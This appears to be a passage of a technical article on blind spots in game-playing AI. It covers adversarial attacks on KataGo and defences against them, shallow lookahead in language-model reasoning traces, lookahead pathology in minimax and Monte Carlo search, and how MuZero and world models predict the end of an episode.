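The attacker loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from exploiting one specific weakness in its opponent rather than from general skill. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. Others have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so ordinary games evidently almost never reached it.

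### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

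*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first was this same training on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had continued and expanded. The second alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

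| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
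| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defended programs still lost to new attackers. The ring attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Human players find all these variants about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to counter one often failed against another.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's search applies this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack became less effective as KataGo searched more, so search could partly correct this mistake.

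The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move, though training the attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train that program. Defending against any one known attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as the defence.

The results for the May 2024 network may not apply to KataGo's 2026 networks, which have had time to train on more positions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, from December 2025, still calls KataGo a state-of-the-art open-source program and cites the attacks as evidence of its imperfections.

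### How far ahead do language models look?

Language models that reason in text before answering often write out moves and replies, which looks like a tree search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this lookahead affects the move the models choose. In the study, 27 models played a tournament of four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board, where players can place a piece on any empty square. The analysis covered 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 models whose full reasoning was accessible. Another language model turned each text into a tree of the moves considered in it.

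The models' deepest lines averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 plies. Earlier research estimated human lookahead in the same game at 4 to 6 plies, but that estimate came from the players' moves, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict the chosen move from each tree with two formulas. One carried values back from the deepest positions by minimax, and the other scored only the position right after each candidate move. The shallow formula predicted better for every model. When only one formula was right, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and minimax 512 times.

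They also edited the reasoning texts of three models and let each model choose again. Removing the discussion of the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference. The failure therefore resembles a backup failure, in which the models analyze later positions but the values of those positions hardly affect the decision. The test isn't conclusive, since a paragraph about the immediate move may already contain a verdict that came from deeper analysis.

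A player that scores only the next position can notice that the opponent has three in a row and is about to win, but it will tend to miss a forced loss that takes several more moves to appear. The study covers only one game, and its reasoning analysis excludes proprietary models such as GPT-5, which show only summaries of their reasoning, so it can't establish how the strongest models of late 2026 plan.

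### Can training remove the blind spots?

The tablebase results are the best evidence that better training can fix these failures. With 400 simulations, Leela's strong network made about 240 times fewer mistakes in four-piece endgames than its weak one. DeepMind reported fixing AlphaGo's problem within months, and every attack on KataGo that was held unchanged became much weaker once the developers trained KataGo against it. Enough of this training might protect against all attacks if the number of distinct attacks is limited, which Tseng and colleagues consider possible.

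In the Go results so far, however, KataGo remained vulnerable to another version of the same attack after nine rounds of training. The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that learns only from games against an opponent that plays the same way is unlikely to discover a weakness they share. Training against a varied population of opponents might avoid this, but they did not test it.

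Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small AlphaZero-style programs on two games with exact solvers. In Connect Four, every one of the 60 games contained a mistake. Even after they added the solver's best moves to the training signal, no game was free of mistakes, though the share of correct moves rose from 79% to 85%. Some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win, because the solver scores faster wins higher.

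Kong and colleagues also studied Chomp, in which players remove blocks of squares from a grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. Solver-supervised training produced perfect play in all 60 games on a 10×11 board. But when they started the same program from random positions on that board, it chose a correct move in only 29 of 35. The program had learned the positions that its own games usually reach, and an opponent who steered the game to other positions could still have found mistakes.

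This evidence doesn't show that every learned evaluation must have such gaps, since the Go programs under attack were all trained in broadly the same way. Search can also repair some gaps. It eventually found the right move in all the chess endgames that Haque and colleagues examined in detail, and it reduced KataGo's losses. But KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, so some blind spots require far more search than a program can do during a game.

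## When does searching deeper make decisions worse?

Lookahead pathology occurs when a deeper or larger search makes decisions worse. In most of the failures described so far, extra search helped too slowly or stopped helping. Nau and Beal discovered the effect independently around 1980. According to *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005), they were trying to explain why minimax search reduces the errors of an evaluation function, but found that it increased the errors in the games they analysed.

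A minimax search with exact rules makes no mistakes if it reaches every final position, so searching deeper can make decisions worse only when the search stops before the end. Deeper positions may be easier to evaluate, which favours a deeper search. But each backup step combines several uncertain values into one, which can increase the errors.

### How minimax can multiply errors

Consider a game with two moves in every position and no draws. A position is lost for the side to move if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent, and won otherwise. Suppose that the final results are independent of each other, and that a share $p$ of the positions at some level are won for the side to move. One ply earlier, the share is $1 - p^2$. The share stays the same from level to level if $p = 1 - p^2$, which gives $p = (\sqrt{5} - 1)/2$, or about 61.8%. With any other share at the end, the same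 player is almost certain to have a forced win every time in a long game, so there would be little to decide.

Now suppose the search stops early and an evaluation function labels each leaf position as won or lost. The function mislabels a lost position with probability $\alpha$ and a won position with probability $\beta$, independently each time.

One ply higher, a lost position has two children, both won for the opponent. Minimax judges it correctly only if both labels are right, so the new error is

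$$\alpha' = 1 - (1 - \beta)^2.$$

A won position usually depends on a single child. In 76.4% of won positions, exactly one move wins, and in the other 23.6% both do. Minimax misjudges the position if both children look won for the opponent. With one winning move, this takes one wrong label and one right one. With two winning moves, it takes two wrong labels. The new error is therefore

$$\beta' = 0.764\,\alpha(1 - \beta) + 0.236\,\alpha^2.$$

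The table starts from 10% error in both kinds of position and applies these two formulas repeatedly. The last column is the chance of picking the right move when one move wins and the other loses. If the search gives both moves the same value, it guesses, so this chance is $1 - (\alpha + \beta)/2$.

| Plies searched below each move | Lost positions misjudged | Won positions misjudged | Right move chosen |
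|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 81.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 27.5% | 75.2% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 48.0% | 63.4% |

One ply of search reduces the errors on won positions but nearly doubles those on lost positions, and the next ply passes the increased errors on to the won positions. While the errors are small, two plies multiply them by about 2 × 0.764 = 1.53, or about 1.24 per ply. A program that searched ten plies below each move would choose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 90% if it evaluated the two positions directly.

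Errors grow faster when each position has more moves. With 30 moves, minimax identifies a lost position only if it evaluates all 30 children correctly. If each evaluation has a 10% chance of being wrong, a one-ply search gets the lost position wrong 96% of the time. Small errors grow by a factor of about 2.6 per ply, up from 1.24.

The calculation depends on three strong assumptions: the evaluation is as unreliable near the end of the game as at the start, it returns only two values, and the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) attributes the first two to Beal's model. Dropping any of the three can change the result.

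### Pearl's game

Nau first dropped the assumption that the evaluation never improves. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), he analysed a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search procedures. Each square of a board holds a 1 with probability 0.382 and otherwise a 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the second player does the same to the remainder with a horizontal cut. They alternate until one square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins.

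An obvious way to evaluate a board is to count its 1s, because the more there are, the more likely it is that the last player can force a win. The count becomes much more reliable as the board shrinks. When one half wins and the other loses, comparing their counts picks the right half 58.8% of the time with fifteen moves left and 94.7% with three left. A deeper search makes worse decisions even though it evaluates boards on which the count is more accurate.

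Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared this with two variations. One keeps Pearl's game but replaces minimax with a product rule that Pearl had suggested. The rule treats each evaluation as the probability that the player who just moved can force a win. That player can do so only if all of the opponent's replies fail, so the program multiplies together one minus the value of each reply.

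The other variation, the incremental game, keeps minimax but sets up the board differently. Every move in the game tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square holds a 1 if the values on the path to it add up to more than zero. Two boards with the same parent share every move except the last, so they tend to be similarly strong.

The table shows how often each program chose correctly with thirteen moves left, when one move won and the other lost.

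| Search depth | Pearl's game, minimax | Pearl's game, product rule | Incremental game, minimax |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 61.6% | 62.0% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 62.2% | 94.7% |
| 9 | 57.0% | 63.7% | 98.1% |
| 11 | 52.1% | 67.7% | 98.6% |

The figures for minimax in Pearl's game come from an exact calculation, and the others from simulations of 3,200 games. Minimax in Pearl's game gets steadily worse with depth, except for a slight improvement from depth 9 to depth 10 (59.2%), and by depth 11 it is barely better than guessing. At depth 12, every program chooses perfectly because the search comes within one move of the end.

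The product rule removes the pathology, presumably because it uses the values of all the replies, while minimax relies on the most extreme value. That value is often extreme because of an error. But the product rule improved actual play only slightly. Nau had the two methods play 3,200 games against each other at each depth, on boards where a game takes ten moves. The product rule won between 47.8% and 54.9% of the games, depending on the depth. Choosing better in some positions doesn't win many more games if a later mistake can lose the advantage.

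### What protects ordinary games

Chess programs didn't show this decline. Nau pointed out that the most successful ones of the time searched as deeply as possible, even if that meant using a faster but less accurate evaluation function. Experts told him that chess evaluations don't improve towards the end of the game either, and if anything are notoriously poor there. Researchers therefore looked for a property of the game tree that chess has and Pearl's game lacks.

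Results from the incremental game suggest that deeper search helps when neighbouring positions are similar. A chess move usually changes only a little, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. In Nau's simulations, this similarity also kept deeper search from becoming harmful when there were more options per move. With seven moves left and two options per move, deeper search helped in both Pearl's game and the incremental game. With five options, going from depth 1 to depth 5 reduced correct choices from 59.4% to 53.8% in Pearl's game but raised them from 96.9% to 99.8% in the incremental game.

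Similarity helps partly because it changes the errors. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* replaced Beal's wins and losses with real numbers, and his fixed error rate with random noise added to each number. In the resulting model, searching deeper does not make decisions worse. Each move changes the true value by a limited amount, so positions close to an undecided one are also nearly undecided, and a little noise can make a slight advantage look like a disadvantage. A deeper search reaches more positions that are clearly good or clearly bad, where the same noise rarely changes which side appears to be ahead.

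Pearl proposed another explanation in 1983. He found that in one class of games, deeper search makes decisions worse unless the evaluation error falls by more than half with each further level. But the pathology disappeared if some games could end early, with final positions scattered at random through all levels of the tree. The search scores a final position exactly, so these positions add no error to the backup. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* describes this result as a threshold on the probability that a position is terminal, above which the tree is no longer pathological.

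The two-move model gives a rough estimate of this threshold. Suppose that a share $t$ of the positions at every level are terminal, with wins and losses in the usual proportion. Each ply multiplies small errors by 1.24 on average, and the terminal positions multiply them by $1 - t$, so the errors stop growing when $t$ exceeds about 19%. With 30 moves per position, the threshold rises to about 62%. Far fewer of the positions in a typical chess search are checkmates or draws, so early endings alone probably don't explain why chess programs benefit from depth.

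A program can also assign an exact value to a non-terminal position if it recognises that one side can force a win. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a paper written in the 1980s, tested this in Pearl's game, where every game lasts the same number of moves. If a board has a complete row of 1s, the player who cuts horizontally is certain to win, because they can keep that row every time and the opponent's vertical cuts can only shorten it. Similarly, a complete column of 0s guarantees a win for the opponent. Abramson added these patterns to the evaluation function, along with a diagonal of 1s, which also wins for the player who moves last. On every other board, the function still counted the 1s.

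For three combinations of board size and number of options, Abramson generated 100 random games. Both players used the same evaluation, but one looked only at the next moves while the other looked further ahead. When the evaluation only counted, looking further ahead sometimes reduced the number of wins. In every such case, this pathology disappeared when the evaluation also recognised the winning patterns.

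The new function helped even where counting wasn't pathological. In one set of twelve-move games, a player who could look ten moves ahead on the first turn won 66 of 100 games with counting and 90 with pattern recognition. Part of that difference comes from the patterns themselves, since the diagonal only helps the player who moves last. With 100 games per setting, small differences between settings could also be chance. But the experiment changed only the evaluation function, not the structure of the game, so it is good evidence that recognising forced wins partway through the tree can make deeper search useful again.

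A search that fails to recognise decisive outcomes may choose a losing move. It also lacks the exact values that would have kept errors from building up elsewhere in the tree.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, later brought the competing explanations together. They identified three main factors:

- the branching factor, or number of moves per position, since more moves make pathology more likely;
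- local similarity, meaning how closely the values of neighbouring positions resemble each other, since more similarity makes it less likely;
- the granularity of the evaluation function, or how many different values it can return, since a function with only a few values makes it more likely.

Granularity matters partly because of ties. Nau proved in 1983 that, under certain conditions and with enough moves per position, a deep minimax search becomes almost certain to give every move the highest possible value, so the program must choose at random. One condition is that the evaluation returns its highest value reasonably often, whatever the neighbouring values are. This is easy to satisfy when there are few possible values and difficult when neighbouring values are similar.

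### Monte Carlo search in unforgiving games

These studies all concerned minimax. Monte Carlo tree search backs up averages, so it avoids minimax's reliance on extreme values, but averaging can cause its own pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan demonstrated this in artificial games they call critical win-loss games.

Each position in such a game is a win for one of the two players. If the side to move is losing, every move keeps it losing. If the side to move is winning, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability $\rho$, called the critical rate. When $\rho$ is 0, no move is ever a mistake, and when $\rho$ is 1, every winning position has exactly one correct move.

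The program can generate the tree as it searches, and the true value of each position is always available, so the experimenters can make the games as deep as they like. The critical rate is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage.

To see what an average over such a tree looks like, let $w_d$ be the share of positions at depth $d$ that are won for the player choosing at the root. If each position has $b$ moves, the expected share of a winning position's children that keep the win is

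$$s = 1 - \rho\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right).$$

When the root player is to move at depth $d$, only won positions have won children, so $w_{d+1} = s\,w_d$. When the opponent is to move, the same reasoning applies to the positions the opponent is winning, so $1 - w_{d+1} = s(1 - w_d)$.

Take two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, which makes $s$ equal to ½. The root player is winning, so one move keeps the win and the other loses it. At depth 1, the shares are therefore 1 and 0. The opponent moves next. Below the winning move, every reply leaves the root player winning. Below the losing move, one of the two replies is a mistake. The recursion then gives these values:

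| Depth from the root | Share won after the winning move | Share won after the losing move | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.031 |

Each ply multiplies the gap by $s$. With two moves, the gap halves every ply and is about two in a million at depth 20. With 30 moves and a critical rate of 1, it shrinks to a thirtieth every ply and is about one in a thousand at depth 3.

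At depth 6, there are 32 positions below each of the two moves. The root player is winning in 22 of them after the correct move and in 21 after the mistake. The correct move leads by exactly one position at every depth from 1 onwards, while the number of positions doubles with each ply. A search that weighted all these positions equally would soon be basing its decision on a tiny fraction of the positions it averaged.

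Minimax would find the winning move immediately if it had the true values. Averaging can find it only if the share of good positions differs between moves, and in these games that difference almost disappears a few plies after the decisive move. Most positions in a broad search lie near its deepest level, so those positions make up most of the average.

Nguyen and Ramanujan's main theorem is based on this. For a critical rate of 1 and a budget of $N$ nodes, it states that UCT becomes pathological if its exploration constant satisfies

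$$C \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}},$$

even if the evaluation function returns the true value of every position. An exploration constant this large outweighs any difference in value. UCT always goes to whichever move it has visited least, and so searches the tree evenly, level by level. As the shares converge, its choice approaches a random guess. In principle, an evenly searched tree with every level complete would still show the winning move's small lead. But a search normally stops partway through a level, and in a deep tree, chance differences in which positions it has reached there easily outweigh that lead.

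The condition requires an exploration constant of at least 330 for 100 nodes and at least about 233,000 for 10,000 nodes, while the chess programs in the trap experiments used 0.4. So the theorem shows that more search can harm UCT in principle, but it doesn't apply to any sensible setting.

The experiments are closer to normal use. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings, most of them 50 plies deep, and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. To imitate a realistic evaluation function, they collected Stockfish's immediate evaluations of chess positions and used a 20-ply search to sort the positions into wins and losses. They then gave each position in the artificial game an evaluation drawn at random from the group matching its true value. They compared the share of correct decisions at each budget with the share after 10 iterations.

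With a critical rate of 1, searching more made UCT's decisions worse at every exploration constant and branching factor tested. Its decisions were good with a tree of around 100 positions and worse with 10,000. This also happened in games 200 and 2,000 plies deep. With a critical rate of 0.9, the effect was clearest in games with many moves per position and at high exploration constants. With a critical rate of 0.5, it almost vanished.

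When the researchers replaced the noisy evaluations with true values, more search led to worse decisions only at high exploration constants. This suggests that, at ordinary settings, more search harms UCT only when there are both evaluation errors and a shrinking gap. With accurate values and little exploration, UCT concentrates on the strongest replies and comes closer to minimax.

With noisy evaluations, minimax also became pathological in the same games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. The Stockfish evaluations can take many different values, which should have offered some protection according to the 2010 account. Nguyen and Ramanujan suggest that how researchers model evaluation errors may matter too. By contrast, UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's game, though memory limits kept those games to 20 plies with two moves per position or 8 plies with five.

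### Does it happen in real games?

Zuckerman and colleagues (2018) note that in all popular games, including chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper almost always played better. The experiments in *When is it better not to look ahead?* covered two chess endgames and modified versions of kalah, a form of Mancala. Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise the result as showing that pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions, isn't widespread in real games but can occur in certain parts of chess and some variations of kalah.

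A high critical rate in one position is not enough to make UCT pathological. Their chess measurements, mentioned earlier, correspond to a critical rate above 0.9 in 40–50% of the sampled positions, which is in the range where UCT became pathological in the artificial games. But the artificial games keep the same rate at every level, so a player who has just been given a winning position can lose it again with almost any move, and the shares of good positions converge quickly as a result.

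By ply 36 in chess, most of the sampled positions had critical rates either below 0.1 or above 0.9. A low rate is likely when one player is a queen ahead, since most reasonable moves keep the win. If a mistake leads to such a position, nearly all the positions below it are bad for the side that made the mistake, so search can detect it from their average value. More search is more likely to make decisions worse where a player must find a long series of precise moves, as in some endgames and long forced attacks. Nguyen and Ramanujan mention that chess could be divided into subgames with high and low critical rates, but they didn't test whether UCT gets worse with more search in the subgames with high rates.

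The artificial evaluations also differ from real ones in that each position's error is independent of its neighbours' errors and equally likely at any depth. A real evaluation function may become much more reliable once a player's mistake has lost a piece, which would help a deeper search. It may also have the same error throughout a family of positions, as KataGo's does with ring-shaped groups. Searching further within that family then can't correct the error, though it doesn't necessarily make the decision worse.

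Extra search seems to have harmed stronger programs in some individual positions. In one chess endgame, for example, a small search replaced Leela's correct first choice with another move. But a search can switch moves for many reasons, so demonstrating lookahead pathology would require a group of positions in which the share of correct decisions falls as the search budget grows. In the four-piece chess endgames as a whole, that share rose sharply.

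Bulitko and colleagues (2003) showed in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* that looking further ahead can lead an agent to choose worse actions even when it has no opponent. This can happen even if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal, and consistent, meaning that its estimate never falls by more than the length of the step just taken. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* found that both properties affect how often the problem occurs, and that consistency matters more. So a robot planning a route alone can't assume that searching deeper is harmless, even with an exact map. A learned model adds its own prediction errors.

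Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against search budget before deploying UCT. An average over all test positions can hide the pathology. Suppose that as the budget grows, accuracy rises from 80% to 85% on ordinary positions, which make up 95% of the test set, but falls from 70% to 50% on the other 5%, which are unforgiving. Overall accuracy still rises from 79.5% to 83.3%. Plotting the unforgiving positions separately would reveal the decline, provided their correct moves are known from a tablebase or an exact solver.

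## What does a learned model predict at the end of an episode and after it?

A learned model can be wrong about where an episode ends as well as about what happens before the end. AlphaZero's search has the exact rules, so when it reaches a finished game, it stops and backs up the true result. Each later visit to the same position adds the true result to the average again.

MuZero's search does not check whether the game has ended, so it uses the network's value even for a finished game, as Schrittwieser and colleagues explain. When the search visits a checkmate a second time, it adds an imagined position after the checkmate and includes the network's value for that position in the average too.

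This matters when the network misjudges the final position. In the earlier example, the program had a safe move worth +0.1 and a tempting move whose harmless replies were worth +0.2. If the search uses the exact result of −1 for the killing reply, it switches to the safe move once that reply gets 8.3% of the visits below the tempting move. If the network values the final position at −0.4 instead, the required share rises to 16.7%. If it values the position above +0.1, no share is large enough.

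### What the training teaches about endings

MuZero learns about endings from its own games. For board games, the training program keeps the latest million games and picks positions from them at random. A representation network turns each position and the ones just before it into a hidden state, a set of numbers that the model uses in place of the board. A dynamics network takes the hidden state and the move that followed in the real game and produces the next hidden state, repeating this for five moves. At each step, a prediction network outputs a value and a policy.

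Training moves these outputs closer to targets taken from the recorded game. The policy target is the share of visits that the search gave each move in that position. In board games, the value target is the final result, so every position in a game that White won has a win for White as its target. Atari games give rewards along the way, so the value target is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The model also learns to predict each reward.

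Suppose the sampled position comes two moves before checkmate. The second imagined move reaches the checkmate, and the remaining three go past the end of the recorded game. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat the checkmate as an absorbing state during training, so the network should keep predicting the same result whatever move comes next. In an Atari game, the value covers only rewards still to come, so the value of an absorbing state is zero.

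Only a small part of the training concerns endings. If a game lasts 80 plies and every position before the end can serve as a starting point, the five-step sequences contain 400 imagined positions, of which five are the final position and ten lie beyond it. None is more than four steps past the end, so the network has to generalise to anything further.

Like a collection of master games, these examples also leave out any checkmate that both sides always saw and avoided.

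The model is not trained to predict whether the game is over. A checkmate and a position that leads to a certain win have the same value target, and none of the model's outputs distinguishes a known result from a confident estimate. Search methods that prove wins and losses need that distinction.

Some endings also depend on earlier positions or moves, so a learned model can't predict them from the current board alone. In chess, a game can be drawn because a position has occurred before or because too many moves have passed without a capture or pawn move. MuZero's network therefore takes the last 100 board positions as input in chess, compared with eight in Go and shogi.

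### What MuZero imagines after a game of Gomoku

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) made these imagined positions visible by adding a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. The decoder had no large overall effect on playing strength. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, on Gomoku, and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. In Gomoku, players take turns placing stones on a 15×15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins.

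One decoded search tree from Gomoku contained legal positions, positions with a stone placed on an occupied point, and positions reached by playing on after a win. The legal positions were decoded accurately and the others were blurry, which suggests that the model had little training on them. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. This didn't change the value, which still favoured Black. The value evidently depended on who won first, since the final arrangement of stones alone doesn't show that.

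Guei and colleagues call the positions after a win beyond-terminal states. These made up a growing share of the search tree as the game came within about five moves of its end, and also as the number of simulations rose towards 1,600. In Gomoku, the growth is more likely to come from the search returning repeatedly to the winning move, since every return after the first has to add a state beyond it, than from a shortage of legal moves, which is the researchers' explanation. A shortage can hardly be the main reason, because their games typically lasted 30 to 40 moves, which leaves at least 185 empty points.

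If the values past the end are correct, these extra states do little harm, because AlphaZero would have used the same simulations to record the same result again. To test this, Guei and colleagues took 500 games from the last stage of training and had the model predict each game from only the first position and the recorded moves. They then continued for another 100 steps and compared the predicted values with the real result. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end.

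This is better than the training would suggest. The model was trained on sequences of only five steps, so it had to keep predicting the result through a whole imagined game and then well beyond the range of its training examples. But a search can go further still. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues give an average tree depth of about 15 for 400 simulations and about 30 for more than 10,000. A large search that starts just before the end could therefore spend much of its effort where the values are no longer reliable, although one side has usually almost won by that point in the game.

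### Growing errors, and what they do to play

The imagined positions became less accurate with each step. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were still clear after a few imagined moves but blurry after 20. The results were worse in the Atari games, with the largest errors for small moving objects. The decoder couldn't clearly draw the ball in Breakout or any of the moving characters in Ms. Pac-Man, even from hidden states computed directly from the real screen.

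A player loses a life in Breakout by missing the ball and in Ms. Pac-Man by touching a ghost, so the decoder failed on the objects that end the game. The hidden state may still contain information about these objects that the decoder never learned to draw, because training penalises the decoder for errors across the whole picture and a missing ball affects only a few pixels.

Guei and colleagues then tested each program with different numbers of simulations. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the program already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once the number of simulations reached the thousands, possibly because errors in the imagined values built up.

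These programs were far weaker than DeepMind's. Guei and colleagues' version averaged about 4,500 points in Ms. Pac-Man and 360 in Breakout, while the original MuZero scored about 243,000 and 860. The original also handled large searches better. Its average score over 57 Atari games rose until about 100 simulations, then stayed roughly level, falling only slightly. In Go, it performed as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with an exact simulator, even with 100 times as much thinking time as in training. Part of the decline in the weaker programs may therefore come from their limited training. Neither study separates errors about endings from other errors in the model.

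Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero plays well despite these errors because its search averages many values. In Go, the average value over a sequence of imagined positions was much more accurate than the individual values, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. They also argue theoretically that UCT, given unlimited simulations, still finds the best move if the average error shrinks to zero.

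That condition is least likely to hold for an ending the model has never learned, since the same error recurs on every visit. In Pong, averaging over more steps had no significant effect, which the researchers attribute to errors that didn't cancel because the values were consistently too high or consistently too low.

### The endings these tests leave out

Gomoku is a favourable case for a learned model. Almost every game ends with five stones in a row, so the endings look alike, and a 35-move game provides one ending for every 35 positions. The 500 test games also came from recent training, so the model had probably learned from these endings or very similar ones. The results therefore don't show how the model would value an ending that was rare in its training games.

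An average over 500 games could also hide a few complete failures. If the model predicted a certain win in five lost games and was exactly right in the other 495, the mean squared error would be only 0.04, even though the squared error in each of those five games would be 4.

Indirect evidence suggests that rarity matters. Guei and colleagues also decoded positions from the first stage of training, when the program played very differently. The final model reconstructed these less accurately, with blurred stones in the wrong places on the boards and missing balls and ghosts in the Atari games. Its predictions for imagined states were generally worse in early games too. But they report predicted values past the end of the game only for recent games. The same test on early games would have been a first check of how the model handles unfamiliar endings.

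A stricter test would use positions where one move ends the game in an unusual way, such as checkmate by promoting a pawn to a knight. An exact simulator could supply the correct result, and researchers could check how the model's error varies with the number of similar endings in its training games.

### Other ways to represent the end

Many world models predict the end explicitly. Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that learn by practising inside a world model, has a separate output for the probability that the episode continues. Recorded episodes provide the training labels: 1 for every step after which the episode went on and 0 for a true end. The agent then uses the prediction to reduce the weight of everything that comes later. In simplified form, the value of an imagined state is

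$$V_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, c_{t+1} V_{t+1},$$

where $c_{t+1}$ is the predicted probability of continuing. A value of 0 cuts off all later rewards, just as an absorbing state does. A value of 1 leaves the ordinary discounted return.

Missed endings and false alarms from this termination predictor can both greatly distort value estimates. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step it survives, with $\gamma = 0.997$. If it never crashes, its value is 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333. After a crash the value should be 0. If the predictor gives a 50% chance of continuing and the model then imagines a normal future, the value after the crash is about 166, so the estimated loss from crashing is only half the true loss. False alarms add up over many steps, so a predictor that wrongly gives every safe step a 1% chance of ending the episode reduces the value of safe driving from 333 to about 77.

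In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The hidden states it predicted drifted into a different region from those it computed from real observations of the same drive, because nothing in the training kept the two together. A termination predictor added to MuZero might therefore fail on predicted states if it had learned only from real observations.

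Designers of simulated robots often write the terminal test by hand. For example, an episode for a walking robot might end when its body drops below a certain height. The program applies this rule to each state the model predicts. The rule is exact and needs no examples of falls, but the predicted state may be wrong. If the model places the robot's body a few centimetres too high, the program can miss a fall. The method also requires a state that contains the relevant quantity. No equally simple rule can recognise a broken cup in a camera image.

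Some models don't predict when an episode ends. This is harmless if every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, but otherwise the rewards predicted after a disaster can offset the loss. Suppose a robot can take a risky route that earns 1 point per step or a safe route that earns 0.5. On the risky route, it crashes at the fifth step, which loses 10 points and ends the episode. Over 30 steps, a model that doesn't predict the end gives the risky plan 4 − 10 + 25 = 19 points and the safe plan 15, so the planner chooses the risky plan. If the model predicted the end correctly, the risky plan would be worth −6.

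Correctly predicting when an episode ends doesn't fix badly chosen rewards, however. If every step loses 1 point, an immediate crash loses 10, and the goal is 30 steps away, a planner that minimises its losses will prefer to crash.

A model can also be a computer program instead of a trained network. A language model writes code that computes the next state, lists the legal actions and tests whether the game is over. Correct code detects a rare checkmate as easily as a common one because the same lines handle both, but a faulty line causes errors in every position it affects. People can check the code by reading it and running it on test positions, which is much harder to do with a network's implicit representation of an ending. This approach suits games and other settings with rules that fit into a program. Writing a program that works out from a video whether a robot has damaged something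 is much harder.

### Why average accuracy hides missed endings

Terminal steps are usually a tiny minority of the data, so a model can miss all of them and still score well. If one step in 1,000 is terminal, a model that never predicts an end is right 99.9% of the time.

A useful predictor can be less accurate than a model that never predicts an end. Suppose 1,000 of a million steps are endings, and the predictor detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other steps. It finds 900 endings and raises 999 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.89%, slightly below the 99.9% of the model that never predicts an end. To compare the two, a researcher needs to know what share of real endings each one finds and what share of its predicted endings are real. For the useful predictor, these shares are 90% and 47%.

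The training signal is weak for the same reason. Termination predictors usually learn by minimising log loss, which is larger when the prediction gave less probability to what happened. A predictor that gives every step a 0.1% chance of being the last has an average loss per step of about 0.008. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0, so learning to recognise every ending lowers the average by only 0.008, while the same network may also be learning to predict thousands of pixels.

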